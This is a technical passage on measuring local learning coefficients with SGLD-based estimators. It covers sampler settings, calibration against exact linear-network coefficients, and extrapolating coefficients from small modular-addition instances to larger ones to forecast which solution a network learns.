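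- Remove one component, such as all the units of one frequency, and compare the rise in loss with the rise in the hand-built network.
- Repeat these checks on the last weights that the sampler visits, because it can drift into another solution.

### The estimator step by step

Lau and colleagues designed the usual estimator. It samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added to every step. For n training examples and starting weights w*, the procedure is:

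1. Compute the loss Lₙ(w*) on the whole training set.
2. Draw a batch of examples and compute the loss and its gradient g at the current weights w.
3. Change the weights by (η/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβg], and add normal noise with variance η to each weight. Here η is the step size, γ is the strength of a restoring force that pulls the weights back towards w*, and β = 1/log n is the inverse temperature.
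4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and record the batch loss each time.
5. Discard the early part of this chain, called the burn-in, and average the remaining losses.
6. Subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ, which is n/log n.

This works because of the volume law. Apart from the restoring force, the chain visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). If the multiplicity is 1, the volume of weights with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), so the chain spends time near excess loss ε in proportion to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). The mean excess loss is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

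For n = 100,000, nβ is about 8,686, so if a solution has λ = 4, the chain's average loss exceeds Lₙ(w*) by only 0.00046. Suppose the loss on single examples has a standard deviation of 1 and the chain averages 10,000 batches of 500 independently drawn examples. The standard error of the average loss is then about 0.00045, which gives an error of about 3.9 in λ. Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and go through it in order, so each complete pass uses the same examples as Lₙ(w*) and most of this noise cancels.

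Noisy labels cause a separate bias when the starting weights are planted. The true weights aren't quite the best fit to a finite noisy sample, so the chain finds slightly lower losses nearby. In a regular model, the estimate averages λ(1 − 1/log n), which is 9% too low at 100,000 examples. Using the planted network's noiseless outputs as labels avoids this.

### What each setting does

| Setting | Usual value | If too small | If too large |
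|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | estimate too low | estimate too high, or the chain diverges |
| Restoring force γ | 1 to 10 | chain reaches other solutions, and the estimate may be negative | estimate too low |
| Chain length | 10,000 to 50,000 steps | estimate too low | extra computing, and more time to escape |
| Inverse temperature β | 1/log n | estimate describes a coarser loss, with an error of either sign | smaller steps needed, and label noise lowers the estimate |

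The step sizes and chain lengths come from Furman and Lau's linear networks, and other networks need their own. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. Cai (2026) measured how it affects the estimate for the one-weight loss u², where λ = ½, in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. The estimate was 0.528 with a moderate step and 0.555 with a step twice as large. Both match the exact values for a chain with those step sizes, so a longer chain wouldn't remove the error.

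A small step makes the estimate too low if the chain doesn't have time to spread out. Take a weight whose excess loss is ½aw², where a is the curvature. With a million examples, η = 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1, a weight with a = 1 settles within a few hundred steps. A weight with a = 0.001 reaches only about 30% of its final variance after 50,000 steps, so it adds about 0.15 to the estimate instead of ½. When this happens, the loss is still rising slowly at the end of the chain. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate.

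Their diagnostic for the step size comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects some proposed steps to correct for numerical error. They calculate the acceptance rate without rejecting any steps and aim for 0.90 to 0.95. A rate below this range indicates numerical error, which a smaller step reduces. Their guide and Furman and Lau's both mistakenly recommend a larger step in this case.

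The restoring force has to keep the chain near the solution without hiding the loss. For the same quadratic weight, a chain that has settled adds

½ · nβa / (nβa + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ only if nβa is much larger than γ. With 100,000 examples and γ = 100, a weight with curvature 0.01 adds 0.23. But a weight that doesn't affect the loss at all spreads over a distance of about 1/√γ, so with γ = 1 it moves by about 1. In the planted tanh network, this is far enough for the spare input weights to reach zero or match a needed unit, where the local coefficient is lower. The estimate then describes a mixture of arrangements. Someone who wants the coefficient of one arrangement should try several values of γ and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes.

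Lau and colleagues say that extra steps don't reduce accuracy, but they also suggest shorter chains when the sampler reaches weights with lower loss than w*. The first claim assumes that the chain can't leave the region around w*. If it can, a larger γ or a smaller step size is safer than stopping before the loss has levelled off.

Setting β = 1/log n makes the estimator unbiased in the limit of large n, by a theorem of Watanabe's. At realistic n, the estimate can be far from the true coefficient even with a perfect sampler. If the spare input weights in the planted tanh network are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the four spare units compute such similar functions that changing two combinations of their output weights hardly changes the network's output. If we treat the loss as quadratic around the planted weights, with 100,000 examples and γ = 1, each of these combinations adds less than 0.01 to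 the estimate instead of ½. The estimate is therefore at most about 3, although the exact local coefficient is 4.

Crossings cause a similar gap. For the loss u²v², which has λ = ½ and multiplicity 2, Cai calculated that a perfect sampler with nβ = 10,000 and a weak restoring force would give an estimate of 0.43. By the same formula, raising nβ ten-thousandfold would increase the estimate only to about 0.46. This estimator therefore can't resolve differences as small as the one between 3 and 17/6 on ordinary datasets.

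### Patterns too weak to register

Chen and Murfet prove that dropping small patterns from the data barely changes the estimate. This is convenient for approximate solutions but a problem for rare skills. Suppose some weights matter only for a pattern that occurs in one example in 10,000, so the curvature of the loss in those weights is about 0.0001. With γ = 1 and 100,000 examples, each such weight adds 0.23 to the estimate. With the same γ and the nβ = 10 that Chen and Murfet used on Pythia-6.9B, each would add 0.0005. If an undiscovered solution differs from the current one mainly in how it handles rare cases, the estimator can give almost the same λ for both.

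One remedy is to make the rare inputs more common in the small example. Changing the frequencies by fixed factors doesn't change λ, as long as the solution is exact on every input and every input keeps a nonzero probability. With the rare inputs more common, the estimate approaches λ at a smaller n. Forecasting the crossover still requires the volume at the real frequencies, so it is useful to measure at both sets of frequencies.

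### Starting weights that are not at a minimum

If the loss still slopes at the starting weights, the chain moves downhill and the estimate falls. For a loss that is linear around w* with gradient g, Cai calculated that the estimate shifts by −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. With 100,000 examples and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.001 in a direction without curvature shifts it by −75. A brief polish therefore has to bring the gradient very close to zero, and a training loss that looks flat on a plot doesn't show that it has.

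Cai also ran the estimator during training of a three-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits. After one epoch, or pass through the data, the estimate was about −3,160. It became positive only between epochs 8 and 9. But a positive estimate doesn't prove that the weights are at a minimum. At epoch 40 the estimate was 253 with the starting loss as the baseline, 117 with the lowest loss on the chain, and 503 with a baseline from the end of training.

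### Calibration on known coefficients

Aoyagi's formula gives exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, so Furman and Lau tested the estimator on these networks. They generated random networks at six sizes, set γ = 1 and the batch size to 500, and discarded the first 90% of each chain.

| Approximate number of weights | Hidden layers | Step size | Steps | Examples | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
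| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

Furman and Lau conclude that the estimator is accurate at all six sizes. They plot the errors instead of summarising them in a number. The counts in the last rows are smaller because computing power was limited and some chains diverged, so the plots leave out the worst failures.

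Their comparison also has a flaw, which they partly acknowledge. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, while the estimator measures the local coefficient at a randomly chosen solution, and that can be higher. For two 12 × 12 matrices and a target of zero, the global coefficient is 54, but the local one is 72 at solutions where the output matrix is zero and the input matrix is invertible, so a perfect estimate there would look 33% too high.

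Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this flaw. They built two sets of linear networks whose exact local coefficients they could calculate. The first set has the most degenerate weights possible, with up to 100 million parameters. The second has more typical weights, which require a harder calculation, so these networks have at most about 10,000 parameters. They tested five samplers, each with a million examples and 50,000 steps:

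- plain Langevin dynamics;
- two versions that adapt the step size of each weight to its recent gradients, one modelled on the optimiser RMSProp and the other on Adam;
- two versions that add momentum, known as SGHMC and SGNHT.

Every sampler could reach an average error of zero at some step size, but with plain Langevin dynamics a significant share of chains diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less between networks.

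Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often a sampler correctly ranked two networks by learning coefficient, which matters most for comparing solutions. The two adaptive samplers did this better than the others in the larger networks, and over a wider range of step sizes. They still ranked networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate estimates. A ranking can therefore be right even when the individual estimates are wrong, at least among linear networks measured with the same sampler settings.

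The type of solution also affected the error. Plain Langevin dynamics underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate weights but was accurate at typical ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical weights, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. These errors don't cancel in a comparison of a very degenerate solution with a less degenerate one, and they could reverse a close ranking. The momentum samplers performed best overall in the networks of up to 10,000 parameters, so they are a sensible first choice for a small example.

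For that comparison, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size that gave the most accurate results on average. A forecaster has no known answer to tune against, but can tune on linear networks of a similar size and then check that the estimate for the real network doesn't depend much on the step size. Too large a step is easier to notice with the RMSProp version, because above a certain step size its estimates jump to many times half the parameter count. With plain Langevin dynamics, too large a step could give plausible but inaccurate values. In a four-layer transformer, where nobody knows the true values, the RMSProp version gave consistent estimates over training, while plain Langevin dynamics didn't.

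As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, the local coefficient of a linear network is always half the number of constrained directions at the best nearby solutions. In the tanh network, λ is lower than that, so success on linear networks doesn't show that a sampler can find such reductions.

The evidence is weaker for nonlinear networks. Furman and Lau compared the estimator with MALA, which uses the whole dataset for every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This shows that small batches added little error, but both estimates could still be wrong, because both methods used the same step size and restoring force, and nobody knows the network's true coefficient.

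Existing theory doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum, but Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. Lau and colleagues also replace the small ball around w* in the definition with the smooth restoring force, and they conjecture that the two give the same coefficient for suitable γ.

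### Other ways to measure

A small example makes it practical to use samplers that would be too slow for a large network. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the same formula but uses the No-U-Turn sampler, which sets its trajectory lengths automatically. The paper notes that the estimate must be positive at a local minimum. This holds only while the sampler stays in the region where w* has the lowest loss, and Lau and colleagues describe chains that leave that region.

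Toru Imai's estimator uses the variance of the loss along the chain instead of its mean. In the distribution derived above, the variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ without the starting loss. But noise from the batches adds to the variance. Cai evaluates each sampled weight setting on several batches, estimates the variance of the noise from the differences between their losses, and subtracts it. On the loss u², where the true value of λ is ½, this correction lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58. In the network trained on digits, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40.

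Using the variance doesn't correct for a bad starting point, since the slope that shifts the usual estimate by −75 shifts Imai's by +75. Because the shifts are in opposite directions, comparing the two estimates is a useful test. Both should approach λ at a proper minimum, so a wide gap between them suggests a slope, a chain that hasn't settled or too coarse a temperature.

*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* instead uses the training loss of the prediction averaged over all the sampled weights. In its numerical experiments, this method had lower bias and variance than Watanabe's and Imai's. It requires the probability of every training example at every sampled weight setting, which takes little compute for a small network and a lot for a large one. The paper tests the method on small statistical models, so it needs separate calibration before anyone uses it on a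 planted network.

Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate picks random directions from the starting weights, finds how far one can go in each before the outputs change too much, and averages the volumes these distances imply. In high dimensions, rare directions contain most of the volume. Consider an ellipsoid with radius 1 along 50 weights and radius 10 along another 50. Its volume is e^115 times that of a ball of radius 1, but a typical random direction gives an estimate of e^34 times, and the average over a thousand directions is still too low by a factor of about e^60. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using gradient information to choose better directions. The remaining errors depend on the shape of the region and may not cancel when two solutions are compared.

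### Accepting a measurement

A measurement is ready to use if it passes these tests:

- The network passes the checks for the intended solution before and after sampling.
- The gradient at the starting weights is small enough that (nβ)²|g|²/γ is well below the estimate, and the average loss on the chain never settles below the starting loss.
- The loss is flat over the part of the chain used for the average.
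- Halving or doubling the step size changes the estimate by less than the difference it has to resolve, and so does moving γ up or down by a factor of three.
- Several chains and several datasets give similar values, and the report of the result includes the number of chains that diverged or gave negative estimates.
- The same sampler, with settings chosen in the same way, recovers the exact coefficients of linear networks of similar size, at both typical and very degenerate weights.
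- The estimate is no higher than the analytic bound for the starting weights, apart from sampling error. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* recommends such bounds as reference values for this purpose.
- If the estimate is below half the rank at the starting weights, a larger n or a smaller γ raises it towards that value. Otherwise the chain has probably left the region or not yet settled.
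- The mean-based and variance-based estimates roughly agree.
- The result comes with β and γ, in addition to the details that any estimate of λ should state.

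## Extrapolating from small instances to large ones

Measuring λ on a small instance helps us forecast it for a larger one only if we know how λ changes with instance size. For example, to estimate λ for addition modulo 113 from measurements at moduli from 23 to 53, we have to fit a law to the measurements and assume it holds above 53, where nobody has checked it.

### Task size and network size

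An instance can grow because the task gets larger, for example when the modulus p increases, or because the network gets more hidden units. Many experiments change both at once, which makes the fitted law hard to reuse.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, measured λ for networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r linear hidden units, using 20 values of r from 1 to 100 and ten runs at each. For a target of rank r, the exact λ is 100r − 0.5r². The main terms of the fitted curve, 87.342r − 0.429r², have the right shape but are 11% to 13% too low over the whole range.

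In this sweep, the rank of the target and the number of hidden units rose together. A network that always has 100 hidden units can learn the same targets, and Aoyagi's formula for linear networks gives its coefficients as well:

| Rank of the target, r | λ with r hidden units | λ with 100 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 3,988 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 50 | 3,750 | 4,688 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

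Doubling the rank from 10 to 20 raises λ by 89% if the network grows with the task and by 5% if it doesn't. The scaling law for each case is exact, but it would give bad forecasts for the other case.

A simple model for extrapolation is something like λ ≈ C · pᵃ · Hᵇ, where p is the task size and H is the width. If every network in the experiment has H = 8p, the data determine only the sum a + b, so the fit can't predict λ for a larger p at the same width. Measuring on a grid, with at least three task sizes at each of three widths, separates a from b.

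### Fitting a law and testing it

1. Write down the candidate laws before measuring. Counting the constrained weights of a hand-built solution at two or three sizes usually suggests one.
2. Measure λ at several sizes, and check at each size that the network still implements the same solution.
3. Set aside the largest sizes and fit every candidate to the rest.
4. Predict λ at the sizes set aside, with error ranges, and drop the candidates that miss.
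5. Refit the survivors to all the data. Where they disagree at the target size, treat the disagreement as part of the uncertainty.

The first step matters because the wrong kind of curve can pass the test. Some of a network's weights usually don't depend on the task size, and they add a constant to the law. Suppose the true law is λ = 40p + 1,024, and we fit a pure power of p to the exact values at p = 23 and p = 37. The fitted exponent is 0.53, although the true growth is linear. At p = 53 the fitted curve is only 3.6% too low, and sampling error would hide that. At p near 1,000 the curve gives about 14,500, while the true value is about 41,000.

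The test extrapolated from a modulus of 37 to 53, a factor of 1.4, while the forecast extrapolated by a factor of 27. As a rule of thumb, a law that held when tested over some factor can be trusted over about the same factor again, which here means up to a modulus of about 76.

Random error also limits how far the fit can be extrapolated, even if the power law is exactly right. If λ is measured with a 5% error at each of five moduli spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 23 to 53, the standard error of the fitted exponent is about 0.08. At a modulus of 1,000, two standard errors then change the predicted λ by a factor of 1.7 in either direction.

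### The sampler can bend the curve

With the usual inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, a sampler's resolution changes with the size of the problem. If the training set is 40% of all input pairs, nβ is about 40 at p = 23 and about 160 at p = 53. By the formula for a settled chain, a weight with a curvature of 0.1 at both sizes and a restoring force of γ = 5 adds 0.22 to the estimate at the smaller size and 0.38 at the larger. In a network made of such weights, the estimate per weight would rise by 73% with no change in λ.

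Fixing nβ removes this effect but can produce the opposite one. When each number is one-hot encoded, an input weight is active for only one in every p pairs. The curvature of the loss along that weight therefore tends to fall as p grows, until it is too small to detect against the restoring force.

Lakkapragada's experiment with polynomials is probably an example of limited resolution. It fitted polynomials of 20 different degrees d, from 1 to 1,000, to 500 examples with inputs between −1 and 1, between −0.75 and 0.75, or between −0.5 and 0.5. A polynomial with d + 1 free coefficients is a regular model, so λ should be (d + 1)/2, or roughly d/2. The estimates were lower than that for all three ranges, and lowest for the narrowest.

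Lakkapragada argues that restricting the inputs makes the model singular because different polynomials then coincide. But two polynomials that agree on a whole interval agree everywhere. Different polynomials can agree on a finite sample, which matters here once they have more than 500 coefficients. With fewer coefficients, the sampler's resolution is a better explanation.

If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of (x⁵)² is about 0.00009. With 500 examples, γ = 1 and the usual β, the coefficient of x⁵ adds about 1% of the expected ½ to the estimate, and higher powers add less. The total stays below 1.5 at every degree, even at degree 100, where λ is 50.5. A curve fitted to these estimates reflects the sampler's settings as much as the polynomials. It's still useful for a crossover near 500 examples, where the posterior doesn't distinguish the high powers either,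 but not for one at a million.

Extrapolation remedies part of the resolution problem. Cullen and colleagues recommend estimating the learning coefficient at several values of nβ, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and extending the line to zero. This removes the leading error at a crossing, where the multiplicity is above 1. For the loss u²v², the line through the two estimates given earlier, 0.43 and 0.46, reaches 0.49 at zero, close to the true ½.

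### A straight line is weak evidence

Lakkapragada also trained autoencoders on 100-dimensional data that lay in an r-dimensional subspace. The encoder had a hidden layer of 128 ReLU units followed by a bottleneck of r units, and the decoder mirrored it. The estimates rose linearly with r (R² = 0.998).

Lakkapragada knew of no other scaling law like it for networks of this kind. The fit rules out some alternatives, such as 100r − 0.5r², the law for the linear networks, because a straight line fitted to that curve has an R² of only about 0.94. But a straight line fitted to a power law with exponent 1.1 would have an R² of 0.999 over the same range, and ten times further out the power law would be about 26% above linear growth.

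The bottleneck again grew with the data, so this law describes scaling the task and network together. The number of weights in the autoencoder is also linear in r, at roughly 25,600 + 256r without biases, so an estimate equal to a fixed fraction of the weights would also have been linear in r.

### Growth with the modulus

Modular addition is the best-studied case of growth in task size. In October 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob measured λ for it at a hackathon on singular learning theory, and Lakkapragada credits their project with inspiring the size experiments. The network used a shared embedding to turn each of the two input numbers into a short vector. It mapped the vectors to a hidden layer with separate weight matrices, added the results, and applied GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A last matrix produced a score for each of the p possible answers.

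Panickssery and Vaintrob used five prime moduli p, up to 53, and averaged the estimates over five runs at each. The estimates were very close to linear in p. Their theory gave an effective dimension of 4p for a minimal solution, one that uses a single frequency. The 4p probably comes from one sine and one cosine for each possible input and each possible answer. The measured slope was close to 8, about twice the prediction.

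They described the estimates as within roughly a factor of two of theory. They defined the coefficient as the effective dimension, 2λ, so a dimension of 4p means λ = 2p. The usual sampling formula returns λ, so if they compared its raw output with 4p, the gap is fourfold rather than twofold. The exponent of p is the same either way.

They suggested that the gap may exist because the sampler was exploring solutions that use at least two frequencies. Every network they trained had learned at least four. At p = 53, the networks learned four to seven frequencies, yet their estimates were within about 10% of each other. If every learned frequency had to be exactly right, λ would have risen in proportion to the number of frequencies.

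To measure memorisation, they replaced modular addition with a table of random answers, symmetric in the two numbers. Such a table has no rule to find, so a network can only store it. They trained on 80% of the pairs, for table sizes p that were multiples of 5 up to 40. For p up to 25, the estimates matched the number of training pairs, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the table is symmetric, the training set at p = 25 has 500 pairs but only about 310 distinct facts, and it isn't clear which number should determine λ. The quadratic scaling is more robust, since both counts grow like p².

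The quadratic fit became worse for p above 25. Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute this to limited capacity, since the number of weights in their network grew linearly with p while the number of pairs to store grew quadratically. They expected larger networks to restore the fit.

The network's capacity also limits how far the quadratic law can be extrapolated. A network of this shape with a 16-dimensional embedding and 64 hidden units has 80p + 2,048 weights, so λ is at most 40p + 1,024 in the interior of the prior's support. If λ for memorising were 0.8p², it would exceed this limit at p = 69. The law must fail by then, because the network can no longer store the table.

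The design has two weaknesses for extrapolation. The two sets of sizes overlapped only between 23 and 25, so the comparison between linear and quadratic growth relies almost entirely on separate ranges. The result for the largest modulus was also the least reliable, because the networks for moduli above 50 had not trained to as low a loss. Panickssery and Vaintrob conjectured that the linear law would continue with longer training, but nobody held out a larger modulus to test this.

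### Growth with the width

They also varied the size of the network, and their largest had more than three times as many weights as their smallest. The estimates were only slightly higher for the larger networks. They expected the true λ to behave this way because they thought redundant weights would add almost nothing to it.

Cullen and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. They used squared error to train networks on 40% of the pairs. Each network had one hidden layer of H units that square their input, as in Gromov's construction. For a given p, the final estimate rose in proportion to H, although networks of every width learned to generalise. They concluded that a wide network doesn't contain the narrow network's solution plus redundant units, since λ would be the same at every width if it did.

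Their formula for a network that has learned the rule, which they call the late stage of training, is

λ = H(3p − 1)/2.

Here each hidden unit has 3p weights, and we subtract one for the scaling symmetry between its input and output weights, which gives 3p − 1. The theorem assumes that the units are in general position, meaning that no special relation between their weights makes some of these directions redundant.

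Measurements can test this formula only weakly. When Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's step size and restoring force, their estimate for the same trained network changed by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the sampler fixed and treated the estimates as correct up to an unknown scale. That leaves only the proportionality to H and p to test, and the network's weight count, 3pH, is also proportional to both. For p = 53, the formula gives 99.4% of half the weight count, so if the formula is right, the network is almost regular.

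The formula also has limits that ordinary widths exceed. It stops growing when the units can produce every possible quadratic function of the 2p inputs, which for p = 53 happens at about 1,900 units. Modular addition imposes a lower limit, because the network receives only 53² = 2,809 different pairs and gives 53 outputs for each. At most 148,877 directions can therefore change its behaviour. The learning coefficient can be at most half of this, about 74,400, and the formula exceeds that from 943 units.

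The mismatch arises because the theorem assumes that two different quadratic functions never agree on all the data, but some agree on every pair of one-hot numbers. In the experiments, the sampler used only the training pairs, for which the limit is about 29,800. The formula reaches that limit at about 380 units. If the estimates keep rising in proportion to H beyond that width, that doesn't confirm the formula.

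The inference about redundant units doesn't hold either. In a network of squared units, the zero output weights of each redundant unit add p/2 to λ, or 26.5 for p = 53. So λ rises linearly with width even if every wide network is just the narrow solution plus redundant units. The slope is 26.5 per unit if the added units are redundant and 79 if they aren't, but estimates with an unknown scale can't determine the slope.

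The activation function may explain much of the difference between the two projects. A ReLU unit with a negative enough input is off for every pair, so its output weights can take any value without affecting the network's output. GELU is close to zero for large negative inputs, so the output weights of redundant GELU units can be nearly as free. A squared unit outputs zero for every pair only when its weights take particular values. If this explanation is right, the 2023 result should carry over to networks with ReLU-like units, and the 2026 result to networks with polynomial units. Running both activations with the same sampler would be an easy test, but nobody has done it yet.

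### A worked comparison with the order reversed

Cullen and colleagues describe learning the rule as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a low λ. For the early, memorising stage they give a range:

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pH/2.

For p = 53 and H = 1,024, the width in their main experiment, the early range is 2,783 to 27,136, and the formula for the late stage gives 80,896. The generalising solution's coefficient is therefore about three times the top of the early range, whereas their account has it lower. They don't compare the two figures.

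Other choices of p and H don't help. A squared hidden unit with random input weights contains the product of a weight for the first number and a weight for the second, and such products span all functions of the two numbers. Up to p² random units are therefore independent, whereas the lower end of the early range assumes that the hidden units produce only 2p − 1 independent features. With independent units, the theorem behind the range gives exactly pH/2, so the ratio of the late formula to the early one is (3p − 1)/p, just under 3, at every p and every width up to p².

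The two formulas describe different models. The early one treats the input weights as frozen at their random starting values, because in that stage the output weights fit the training pairs while the input weights hardly move. The model is then a linear regression on 1,024 fixed features with 54,272 output weights, and the 108,544 input weights aren't counted. In the late formula, all the weights can move. Comparing the two repeats the error Skalse warned about, which is treating λ as a property of the solution alone when it depends on the model. Lakkapragada found something similar in a side experiment on fitting sine waves, where a wide network that memorised had a lower estimated λ than a generalising linear regression on sines and cosines.

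Their appendices contain the proofs but no reconciliation. Two remarks about effective width come closest. If the trained network uses only H_eff distinct non-zero units, Cullen and colleagues replace H with H_eff in the late formula. They also warn in their limitations section that trained networks may have a lower λ than the formula gives. For p = 53, the late value falls below 27,136 if H_eff is at most 343, about a third of the units.

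This repair conflicts with their view that the growth with H in the width experiments is a sign that wider networks use their extra units. It also omits a constraint on the other units' weights in the full network, which must keep those units silent.

| Count for p = 53, H = 1,024 | λ |
|---|---|
| Half of all the weights | 81,408 |
| Late formula, all units in use | 80,896 |
| Early formula, input weights frozen | 2,783 to 27,136 |
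| Late formula, 156 units in use | 12,324 |
| The same 156 units, plus 868 silent ones | 35,326 |

The last two rows use the construction with six units for each of the 26 frequencies. It needs no extra unit for the constant here, because the loss Cullen and colleagues use does not depend on each output's average. Most of the 35,326 comes from the silent units.

A fair comparison lets all the weights vary in both cases. For a memorising network whose input weights are still random, the general formula gives 80,896. If we measure the loss from the network's own outputs on the full table, the number of outputs reduces this to about 74,400. The figure for the generalising solution is at most 35,326. This matches the order Cullen and colleagues describe and their sampling estimates, which fell as the networks began to generalise. But the argument holds only if the memorising network's units are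 in general position, which training doesn't guarantee.

### When to extend a fitted law

The solution has to stay the same, including the parts of it that grow. With squared units and exact answers, a network needs all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, so the number of units in use grows with p and λ grows like p². A classifier that only has to give the right answer the highest score can manage with a few frequencies, and its λ then grows linearly. For squared units, and leaving out the silent ones, the late formula with six units per frequency gives:

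| Frequencies in use | λ at p = 53 | λ at p = 113 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at both sizes | 2,370 | 5,070 | 2.1 times |
| All of them | 12,324 | 56,784 | 4.6 times |

So a forecaster should count the frequencies in use at each measured size and extrapolate that count along with λ. If the count grows with p, the linear law will underestimate λ at large p.

The learning coefficient should not reach an upper limit between the measured sizes and the target. One limit is half the weight count. For a half-rank formula like the one above, another is half the number of outputs over all possible inputs. The network must also be wide enough for the solution. With 1,024 squared units and six per frequency, the exact construction fits for moduli up to 342. For larger moduli, the network would have to use some other solution, so an extrapolation at fixed width would not apply.

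The memorising law from 2023, λ ≈ 0.8p², extrapolates to about 10,200 at p = 113, but the example network with 64 hidden units can't have a λ above about 5,500. That network is too small to memorise the table, so it has no memorising solution for the rule to displace, and a crossover calculated from the extrapolated value would be meaningless.

The growth of λ with the number of redundant units needs a separate law. For squared units with many inputs, each redundant unit adds about p/2 to λ. For tanh units with one input and one output, λ at a zero target grows only like the square root of H, as in the wide-network formulas above. For ReLU units, λ may not grow at all. Extrapolating a law fitted at one width to another requires knowing which of these cases applies.

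If any of these conditions fails, counting the constrained weights at the target size is better than extrapolating. The count may be much too high, but it is an upper bound for the target network and task, while an extrapolated value could be wrong in either direction. An extrapolated value above the count shows that the fitted law no longer holds at that size.

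## Ranking two undiscovered solutions from uncertain estimates

To predict which of two undiscovered solutions will displace the current solution, S, first, a forecaster has to compare their crossovers with S. At a crossover, n / log n = Δλ/ΔL, so the solution with the smaller ratio Δλ/ΔL, measured from S, displaces S first. The solution with the higher λ can therefore come first if it lowers the loss enough.

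### Adding a rival to the worked crossover

In the worked crossover, S has λ = 20, and A has λ = 60 and a loss 0.01 nats lower, which puts A's crossover at about 42,600 examples. The example here treats the 60 as an upper bound from a hand-built network and adds another undiscovered solution, B, whose loss is 0.02 nats below that of S. The only known construction of B has 300 constrained weights, so B's λ is at most 150. With both upper bounds, the ratio of extra λ to loss advantage over S is 40/0.01 = 4,000 for A and 130/0.02 = 6,500 for B, which puts B's crossover at about 72,800 examples. On these figures, A's crossover comes about 30,000 examples before B's.

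Suppose somebody then finds a way to build B with 160 constrained weights, and its true coefficient is 80. The ratio falls to 3,000, and B displaces S at about 31,000 examples, before A. The bound of 150 was correct all along. Other values of B's coefficient give:

| λ of B | B overtakes S | B overtakes A | Order in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31,000 | 19,800 | S, then B |
| 90 | 36,800 | 31,000 | S, then B |
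| 100 | 42,600 | 42,600 | all three tie at once |
| 120 | 54,500 | 66,600 | S, then A, then B |
| 150 | 72,800 | 104,000 | S, then A, then B |

If B's coefficient is below 100, A never holds most of the posterior, because B overtakes it while S is still ahead of both. A forecast of "A, then B" would then be wrong that A takes over at all, as well as about the order. If B's coefficient is 150, B overtakes S at 72,800, but A has already taken over by then, so B takes over only at 104,000. Chen and colleagues derive the general condition that the ratio Δλ/ΔL must rise from each transition in a chain to the next, and a solution that would violate this condition is skipped.

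### Two upper bounds cannot give an order

An upper bound on λ gives the latest sample size at which a solution can displace S. Saying that A comes first requires the latest crossover for A and the earliest for B, so it takes an upper bound on A's coefficient and a lower bound on B's. With λ_S, λ_A and λ_B for the three coefficients, A comes first if

λ_B − λ_S > (ΔL_B / ΔL_A) · (λ_A − λ_S).

B's loss gap is twice A's, so this becomes λ_B > 2λ_A − λ_S. Since λ_A is at most 60 and λ_S = 20, proving that λ_B exceeds 100 would show that A comes first. Proving that B comes first would require a lower bound on λ_A. If λ_A were at least 50, a construction of B with fewer than 160 constrained weights would be enough. The existing construction, with 300 constrained weights, cannot show that B comes first, because λ_A would have to exceed 85 and it is at most 60.

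Upper bounds can rank real solutions badly, as in the linear network with 12 inputs, 12 hidden units and 12 outputs. The theorem in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives 72 for targets of every rank from 0 to 11, while the exact coefficient is 54 at rank 0, 59.5 at rank 2 and 67.5 at rank 6. Suppose one person applies the theorem to the rank-0 solution and another finds the best weights for the rank-6 solution. Their bounds are 72 and 67.5, so the simpler solution looks more complex. Both bounds are valid, but their order is wrong because the second person searched harder.

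### Lower bounds have to cover every implementation

Constructing a single parameter setting gives an upper bound on λ, but half the rank at that setting is a lower bound only for its neighbourhood. A lower bound for the whole solution must also cover settings that nobody has thought of.

Graziani gives an example of each situation. In some polynomial networks, three weight settings for one function are known, and each has the highest possible rank. That proves λ ≤ d/2, where d is the number of weights minus the number of continuous symmetries. We don't know whether λ equals d/2, because nobody has listed all the real settings that compute the function. In another network, the complete list consists of three families, all of the highest rank, so λ is exactly 4.

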